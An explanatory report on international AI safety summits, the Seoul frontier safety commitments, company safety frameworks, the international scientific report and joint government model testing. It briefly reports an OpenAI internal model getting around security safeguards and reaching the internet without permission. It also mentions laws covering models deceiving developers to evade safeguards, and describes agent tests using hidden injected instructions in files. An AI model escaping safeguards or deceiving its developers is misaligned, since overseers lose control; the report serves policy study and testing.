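It is unclear how much their signatures would matter. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told Perrigo that frontier AI development happens in the United States, a little in China and "basically nowhere else". He concluded that nothing forces those two countries into a global conversation. This is a good reason to give the American and Chinese columns of the table more weight than the total, though he underrates what a large market such as the EU can demand.

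### The case for changing the subject

Supporters of the change think the first summits were too narrow, and they have several good arguments. They generally do not think they abandoned anything important.

One concern is who gets to use AI. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Paris summit that power over AI "sits in the hands of a few" and that most developing countries were "left out in the cold", according to the United Nations. He feared a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". A government that lacks AI may reasonably worry more about getting it than about the most advanced models going wrong. It may also see a strict safety regime as one more barrier, written by countries that already have the technology. Brookings attributed much of the shift from safety to adoption to governments' fear that economic and regulatory obstacles would exclude them, or that they would have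 to use systems that did not fit their needs.

India offered a practical alternative. It wants to run AI on the digital systems that already deliver its public services, in 22 languages, rather than build every part of its AI industry from scratch. For a country with little money for data centres, this approach is more useful than a discussion of how to test a frontier model.

There is also a political argument for wider membership. In NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute said the world benefits when people don't see AI only as a race between the United States and China. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, praised India's slogan about the welfare and happiness of all, which she thought no credible Western summit would have used.

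Kratsios made a similar argument from the opposite political side. He said that focusing on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. The argument has some merit, because large firms can afford compliance work that a start-up cannot. But the thresholds planned in Seoul were for frontier models, which only a few very rich companies can train, so a rule limited to those models would cost a small firm in Nairobi very little.

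Wider participation can also improve safety work. The ministers in Seoul recognised that testing methods must account for different languages and cultures. A safeguard that blocks a dangerous request in English may fail in another language, and testers are more likely to discover this if they include speakers of that language.

### What the critics say was lost

None of these arguments required governments to drop the thresholds. In Seoul, ministers had put safety, innovation and inclusivity in the same statement, with a section on each. They could have kept the deadline and still expanded the work on innovation and inclusivity.

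The complaint is stronger because AI had become much more capable in the meantime. At the New Delhi summit, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as able as a human in all areas, could arrive within five years. The governments at the summit then endorsed a text that does not contain the word "risk".

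Critics also doubted that the new agenda was serious. Perrigo thought the Paris and New Delhi summits were as much trade fairs and advertisements for their hosts as diplomacy. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer and civil liberties activist, was still waiting for discussions of job losses, power infrastructure and AI's effect on artists. According to Dawn, experts criticised the declaration for listing voluntary initiatives instead of concrete pledges.

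This criticism applies to development as much as to safety. The New Delhi signatories took note of a charter, but they did not promise poorer countries any money, computing power or access to models by a certain date. People who care more about access than frontier risk therefore have nearly as much reason to be disappointed with the declaration as people with the opposite priority. The firmer offers of help came from national schemes outside the declaration, such as the American export programme, where the donor chooses the terms.

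Some work on safety continued at the New Delhi summit. Bengio presented the new edition of the scientific report, and researchers and civil society groups held sessions on testing. Brookings saw safety persisting there as a practical problem of testing and standards. That fairly describes what specialists were doing, but ministers were no longer doing this work.

### What Switzerland is planning for Geneva

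Switzerland will hold the fifth summit at Geneva's Palexpo centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's two priorities are to use AI's opportunities for "prosperity and progress for all" and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" was missing from the New Delhi declaration. But the second priority is about using AI, while much of the Bletchley and Seoul agenda was about what companies should do before anyone uses a model. The Swiss government could still add this, because it has deliberately left the framework open to new developments.

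The government has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of shaping the summit's direction. She ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Her job is to set the summit's scientific and international position, bring in senior participants and suggest possible results. She has experience of getting many governments to fund and run a scientific institution together, which has never been achieved through the summits. But her summit post is temporary and she has only one meeting to prepare, whereas CERN has a treaty, a budget and a permanent staff.

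The Swiss government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the Geneva summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, said in September that he was convinced it would succeed despite the rather small budget, as reported in Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Before the summit, Switzerland will hold a series of events called Road to Geneva, where governments, businesses, researchers and civil society can give their views.

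Rösti had already described some of the Swiss aims in July, when he announced the dates at a UN meeting. He wanted everyone to take part in AI, including developing countries, and better links between rule-making, science and practical uses, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also said that governance had to be "operational". The threats he listed were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. He did not list biological weapons or loss of control, but he was speaking there for a coalition of about 40 countries concerned with freedom online, so this can't be taken as the full Swiss list.

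Some Swiss politicians want more from the summit. On 25 November 2026, the member of parliament Gerhard Andrey wrote in *Parldigi direkt* that it must not end with just a nice group photo. He argues that this is a critical moment in human history, with AI systems growing more powerful within weeks and months, and he wants Geneva to be one of the few summits that change the course of events (Andrey, 2026).

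Switzerland is at least well placed to reopen the question of thresholds. It has signed all four texts, including the one in which ministers promised to work on thresholds, and as host it will write the first draft of the next text. The United Arab Emirates, due to host in 2028, has also signed all four. If the Swiss put a new deadline in the Geneva text, the next host will be a government that has already accepted one.

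## The safety commitments companies made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, eight promises from companies that build frontier AI. The companies had until the Paris summit to publish their own risk thresholds, and most eventually published something. Ministers set themselves the same deadline for shared thresholds and missed it.

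### What the companies promised

Take the rule about testing for biological weapons again. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a company that kept all eight promises would go through roughly these steps:

1. Assess how much the model could help someone make a weapon, before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set a threshold at which the risk would be intolerable, explain the choice, and monitor how close the model is to it.
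3. Say how it will keep the risk below the threshold, for instance by changing how the model behaves or by protecting its weights from theft.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, continue only if the company judges that the risk left after safeguards would stay below it. If no safeguard can achieve that, do not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Give named people the responsibility and resources for this work, and keep improving the methods.
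6. Report publicly on all of it, except where that would increase the risk or give away too much commercial information, and explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to judge the results.

The companies agreed to set this out in a published policy, now usually called a frontier safety framework.

The fourth step, the promise to stop, is the strongest, and no government had promised anything like it. But the companies were free to change their approach to all eight promises, so a company could withdraw this one without violating the text, as long as it publicly explained why. Anthropic later did something close to this.

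The second step depended partly on governments, because the companies said their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements their home governments had joined. Ministers did not agree on a common limit for biological risk, so the companies had none to align with.

### Who signed and who published

Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined the original sixteen on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, as MLex (2025) reported. The table uses the count in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models.

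| Country | Published a framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral AI |

That makes 12 of 20, including xAI, which is slightly generous because its document was a draft. Leaving out IBM and Samsung is slightly harsh, since IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither covered severe risks in the way the commitments required.

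According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the twelve companies announced over half of their frameworks in 2025, either in the last six weeks before the deadline or after it. The companies that had published nothing still had not done so by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the same twelve.

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, though *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the failure is not specific to China. Five of the eight companies without one come from elsewhere. The chief executive of Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, but by the following summer the company still had no framework. Chinese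 developers must follow their government's binding rules on AI, which may make a voluntary document seem less necessary to them, but Zhipu had promised to publish one.

### What happens when a model reaches a biological threshold

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and is more detailed than most. Suppose the company is preparing a new model and suspects it would help someone make a biological weapon.

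Staff first have to decide whether the model has reached either of two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known kind of weapon that might cause catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists.

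Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has breached a threshold. This is honest, since the tests change as models improve. But the companies that made the Seoul commitments also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a breach has occurred, and an outsider would find that difficult without this detail.

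If the model has reached the lower threshold, Anthropic can still release it with the protections it already uses. These include classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges), with exemptions for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, who might need them. The company also pays people who find ways around the safeguards and protects the weights against theft. Anthropic expects these measures to meet the standard it recommends for the industry, which calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The company does not guarantee this, because attackers adapt their methods.

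At the higher threshold, Anthropic's own plans differ more from its recommendations for the industry. It plans to extend the same protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and send governments recommendations for detecting them early. For the industry, it recommends safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. That would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

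The company then publishes a risk report, with some details removed, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. It also aims to have outside experts review the report.

So a model can reach either biological threshold without triggering an automatic halt. The Seoul text requires the remaining risk to be below a line, but Anthropic now weighs risk against benefit, so a sufficiently useful model could pass Anthropic's test and still be over the Seoul line. Anthropic can also move the line. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

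### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Companies' safety policies are hard to compare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which a given capability triggers a given response. But companies divide up the capabilities differently. Amazon uses "critical capability thresholds", while Microsoft rates risk from low to critical and requires further review and safeguards at the top two levels. It is hard to tell whether a biological risk rated "high" at one company would meet any threshold at another.

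*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. These covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and who is in charge of doing so, and drew on practice in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, though the researchers allow that this may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious finding is that many commitments are too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word.

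The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the latest comparison of companies, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. Seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Grade for framework | Overall score (A+ = 4.3) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
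| Anthropic | Signed and published | B- | 2.66 | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed and published | C+ | 2.28 | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Signed and published | C | 2.01 | Signed |
| Meta | Signed and published | C- | 1.32 | Declined |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Signed, not published | D- | 0.88 | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- | 0.87 | No public position |
| xAI | Signed and published | D | 0.65 | Signed the safety chapter only |
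| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | 0.47 | No public position |
| Mistral | Signed, not published | F | 0.33 | Signed |

Whether a company signed in Seoul predicts little about its score in this table. Mistral signed and came last, and Alibaba, which did not sign, scored almost the same as Zhipu, which did. Whether a company published a framework is a better predictor, although xAI published one and still failed overall. The reviewers found that nobody at xAI had defined authority to act when a model reached a threshold.

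The index's grades are stronger evidence of how open the companies are than of how dangerous their models are. The experts relied mostly on what companies disclose and had to assume it was true, so a secretive company with good practices would score badly. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire. The reviewers could also weight the evidence as they liked, and one of the 37 indicators is support for the open letter on superintelligence, which measures agreement with a policy more than safety.

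Two years after Seoul, Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they were still doing so. There is also reason to doubt the promise to protect model weights. A study of earlier voluntary commitments, cited in the 2025 edition of the scientific report, found that companies had done best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing weights. Weak security matters because a company gains little by withholding a dangerous model if someone steals its weights.

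### The dispute over the promise to stop

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its first framework to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level of danger and the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. The third version, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February 2026, no longer includes a promise to pause regardless of what competitors do.

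Anthropic argues that the world's risk depends on every developer, not just the most careful one. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic would also lose its ability to study the most capable models, and the world might end up less safe. The company therefore separated what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks every developer should do. It promises to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

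The experts on the index panel did not accept this. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute recommended that the company reverse it. They worry that if every company waits for the others to stop, none will, however dangerous the models become.

Anthropic has good reason to think that a pause by one company might achieve little. It is less clear why it had to drop the promise in February, since it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It changed its policy openly and gave its reasons, which is all the Seoul text requires and is better than quietly ignoring the promise. But the promise to stop was the main thing that made the Seoul commitments more than a statement of good intentions.

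Other companies besides Anthropic also retreated. According to the same index, OpenAI's updated framework allows it to adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do, Google DeepMind has in effect voided its commitments to pause, and Meta has weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, as saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff".

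Under its condition, OpenAI can relax a safeguard if a rival is careless, while Anthropic's condition gives it a reason to add one if its rivals are careful. Anthropic's version is better, but it has no effect until the company is confident about what the others are doing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all endorsed the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on identical, verifiable terms.

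In the autumn, two of these companies slowed down anyway. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the decision.

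These delays suggest that a company can act alone despite competition, although each company chose when to begin its delay and can choose when to end it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but still calls a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

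A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The Seoul commitments formally cover such models, since the companies agreed not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not control. They also agreed to secure the weights of unreleased models. But they promised to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate", and outsiders cannot easily ask about a model they do not know exists.

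Practice seems to lag behind the text. The index reviewers found that companies still do too little to examine the risks of internal use. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing fitted in with use by its own staff, and it reported that the testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use". Google DeepMind has added internal deployment to its framework, and Anthropic's August risk report covers unreleased models and a review before staff begin using a new one.

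For biological weapons, releasing a model publicly is probably more dangerous than using it internally, because far more people could misuse it. Internal use matters most when companies use AI to build better AI. Anthropic has a separate, unusually precise threshold for this. A model reaches it if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects two years of AI progress in one, at the normal rate, and automated research is a plausible cause. For example, if better methods and more computing power together normally had the effect of multiplying computing by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

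*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Anthropic applied its framework more cautiously than it had to by declaring the threshold met before any one model had clearly reached it.

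The consequences are less strict. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, examine its models' behaviour systematically, pursue much stronger security, and publish the results for outside review. The plan does not include a halt. In late November the company added an experimental rule that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit.

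### Which promises have become law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act built on companies' frameworks, according to GovAI. The laws mostly turn the companies' promises to assess, publish and report into legal duties.

In the EU, the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Until European technical standards are ready, in August 2027 or later, companies may follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of guidelines for meeting those obligations. Meta declined to sign the Code and must comply with the Act in some other way. Mistral signed, though it never published the framework it promised in Seoul. The Code's safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing a systemic risk. These developers must explain how they intend a model to behave and which requests it should refuse, and must report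 a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on its severity.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer is large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours. These rules fill a gap, since OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

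California's SB 53 requires a company to follow its own safety framework, but it does not impose the Seoul promise to stop on all companies. A company that writes that promise into its framework therefore takes on a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The federal government has preferred another voluntary text. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: controls on each model, an internal team to test the controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of the board. The auditor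 is an advance on the Seoul commitments, which all six had already signed and under which they only had to explain whether outsiders were involved. None of the layers sets a threshold for stopping. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, and no Chinese company is part of it.

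## Shared evidence: the international scientific report and joint government testing

A rule against releasing dangerous models can work only if governments agree which ones are dangerous. Companies mostly make that judgement about their own products, and neither Beijing nor Washington has much reason to trust the other's companies. Two projects that grew out of Bletchley could give governments some shared facts: a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, and a network of AI safety institutes whose staff test models together. China takes part in the report but not the network, while the United States belongs to the network but no longer backs the report.

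### How the scientific report is written

A team of more than 30 people writes the International AI Safety Report under Bengio's direction. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The team then sends a full draft to an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers consider all the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate", according to the latest edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

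A government's nominee can object to a passage but can't remove it, because Bengio has the final say. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Governments gave up control of the text, and in return the writers follow the Bletchley rule against policy recommendations.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also avoids recommending policies, but it gives governments much more control. Scientists write its assessments, then government representatives approve each summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. This is slow, and a reluctant government can weaken a sentence. But a government that has argued over every line will find it harder to dismiss the result later.

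Bengio's team publishes faster than the IPCC, whose full assessments take five to seven years. If an AI report took that long, most of the models it described would be obsolete by the time it came out. The team published an interim report in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, two short updates that October and November, and the second full edition in February 2026. The trade-off for this speed is that no government has formally accepted any of the AI report's findings.

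Britain also has a larger role in the report than any one country has in the IPCC. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat together with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, and the British Crown owns the copyright. The scientists come from a wider range of places, with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing among the senior advisers and many of the writers working at American universities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2026 draft, but no Chinese AI developer is on the list of industry reviewers.

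### Who backed each edition, and what they were told

Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated panel members for the first full edition. For the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists 29 countries, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy economies). The 29 are Mexico, New Zealand and every country that originally signed the Bletchley Declaration except the United States. Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the report this time.

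The refusal did little scientific harm to the report because American researchers and companies kept contributing. The political harm is greater, because American and Chinese officials who disagree about a danger can no longer cite a current summary of the evidence that both governments have supported, although that support never meant they agreed with the contents.

The first edition covered many harms, including those related to bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second covers only risks from the most capable models, partly to avoid repeating the work of a new UN scientific panel. It groups these risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as job losses.

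Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also report more evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks.

The International AI Safety Report says governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may already have come to harm. The short updates were meant to help by reporting new findings between editions. The October update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the November update covered safeguards and how companies manage risk.

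Even so, the report goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 it said that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By the spring, the AI Security Institute was reporting that the length of cyber tasks models could complete in its tests was doubling every few months, and that the pace was increasing.

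It is also hard to find cases where the report has changed what governments agree to. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who later collected signatures in New Delhi, highlighted capability thresholds and if-then commitments as practical ways to reduce severe failures. About two weeks later, his government's summit produced a declaration that mentioned neither. He apparently accepted the report's evidence, but that wasn't enough to get these measures into a text that nearly 90 governments would sign.

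### The institutes change their names

Government testers from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In their founding *Mission statement* (2024), the members said they wanted to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". Within 13 months, the British and American institutes and the network itself had all dropped "safety" from their names.

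In February 2025, days after refusing to sign the Paris statement, Britain became the first country to rename its institute, changing the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. The institute had already concentrated on severe risks, such as AI helping people make biological weapons, so its work changed less than the new name might suggest.

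The American change went deeper. According to its *Guidelines*, the U.S. AI Safety Institute used to write guidance on reducing the risks of advanced AI, including a draft on how developers should prevent deliberate misuse of their models. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes CAISI's aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence", so CAISI is unlikely to propose inviting China.

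The centre seems to have changed its name again, to match the Trump administration's new term for AI. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in October 2026, lists the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence as a partner, which is apparently CAISI.

In December 2025, after a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain took over as coordinator. Members now say their work should help businesses and governments trust AI enough to adopt it. The new name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. All ten founding members were still listed when the network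 met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

From the beginning, members had been studying how to measure AI, so the new name partly describes work they were already doing. They have never tried to decide together whether a particular model was safe to release.

### The same test in three countries

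Staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024. Each team tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same public sets of questions. They chose easy ones to find out whether three governments could get the same answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

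| Institute | School maths problems, first score (%) | After correction (%) | Reading comprehension (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, the American and Singaporean teams showed the model the same eight worked examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 percentage points. The teams shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write on each problem. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to within 0.2 points of the American one.

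The reading test was harder to reconcile. Some of its questions have no answer in the passage, so testers can see whether a model invents one. The F1 score combines precision (*P*), the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall (*R*), the share of the correct answer that the model gives:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The score combines precision and recall, so a model with 90% precision and 70% recall would score about 79%. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, and got a score 9.4 points higher than the British team's. No team had made a mistake, but they had asked for the same thing in different ways.

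A gap this large would matter a great deal if a score decided whether a company could release a model. If a score above 80% on a biological test classed a model as dangerous, a model with these results would be classed as dangerous in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore.

### Testing across languages and testing agents

The American team also tested the model in 14 languages and found that it did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. The members looked further into language differences in their second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain. They presented it in Paris in February 2025 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). They gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages to test whether safeguards against crime, privacy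 violations and other harms held up in each. How well the safeguards worked varied with both the language and the kind of harm.

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that can plan and use tools such as email or a web browser. Members released the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest exercise the network had run. Every member except the United States took part, though the testers used software that CAISI had written.

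Singapore led the first half, on fraud and leaks of private information. Its staff gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that mistakes could do no real harm. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. Some tasks were easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password.

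The larger, closed-weight model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23%. In the second exercise, which used ordinary conversation, some pass rates were as high as 99%. The models and tasks were different, so Seah and colleagues treat the drop only as a sign that agents are probably harder to make safe.

These scores also mix danger with incompetence. An agent could fail by helping a fraudster, by refusing an innocent request or, on some tasks, by using a tool incorrectly. The Canadian testers found a similar problem in Farsi, where agents often started a harmful task but could not finish it. The testers expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

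Human reviewers then checked the grades that two other AI models had given the results. One model disagreed with the reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient. The reviewers also disagreed among themselves, for example over whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

Britain led the other half, on hacking. British, Australian and EU staff gave two open-weight models 119 puzzles in which an agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The models succeeded in about 68% and 57% of attempts on the easier set of 79, and about 10% and 8% on the harder set of 40. The choice of puzzle set affected the results far more than how the testers ran it. Neither changing the instructions nor removing one of the agents' tools had a significant effect,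 although instructions had mattered in the 2024 reading test. When testers removed the tool for running Python programs, for instance, the agents ran Python another way.

The testers also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually named "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Technical faults appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Someone who saw only the scores would have taken all of these failures as evidence that the models were weak at hacking.

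Smaller groups have continued the work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data during routine tasks, when nobody is attacking them. In May 2026, the British and Australian institutes agreed to share research findings and work together on good testing practice.

### What accepting another country's test would require

Under mutual recognition, governments would accept one another's test results instead of repeating the tests. A company could have its model tested for biological risk in Britain, for example, and Japan would accept the result. This would save a lot of work, but no members of the network have agreed to it, and the joint tests show how much they would have to settle first.

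They would need to be sure they were judging the same version of a model. A model with its safeguards switched off can behave very differently from the one customers use, and companies often update models after release. They would also need a common method. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published in July 2026, partly provides one. It recommends that testers always score answers in the same way but allows them to adapt their instructions to each model when they want to know the most it can do. This is sensible because instructions that suit one model may work badly on another, but differences in instructions caused the 9.4-point gap in 2024.

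The guidance also leaves out most of what a biological test would need. It covers tests that a computer can mark automatically, and excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies that compare people using a model with people using only an internet search. Such a comparison would be the most direct way to find out whether a model helps someone make a weapon. The network may later cover some of what the guidance excludes, and plans to turn to agents next.

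The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results, so even a fully agreed test would leave open what level of risk is intolerable, which the Seoul thresholds were supposed to settle.

Disclosure is another difficulty. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the members agree others should in principle be able to repeat a test. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the Canadian institute's view that testers should publish enough for others to understand and trust their results, but could withhold biological questions and methods for defeating safeguards. Allies could exchange this material in private, but rivals probably could not, because a Chinese official would need to see an American test to trust it, and Washington would most want to hide the most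 revealing parts.

An institute also needs access to the model it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but point out that it has no legal power to demand access. It depends on the companies' goodwill. If Japan relied on British tests, its protection would depend on American companies continuing to cooperate with the British institute.

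### China's own association

China was not invited to join the network when it started. Shortly before the Paris summit, China put forward its own counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). The Chinese name is closer to "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is more accurate because the organization brings together experts from existing universities and research bodies, while the British institute is a single government laboratory.

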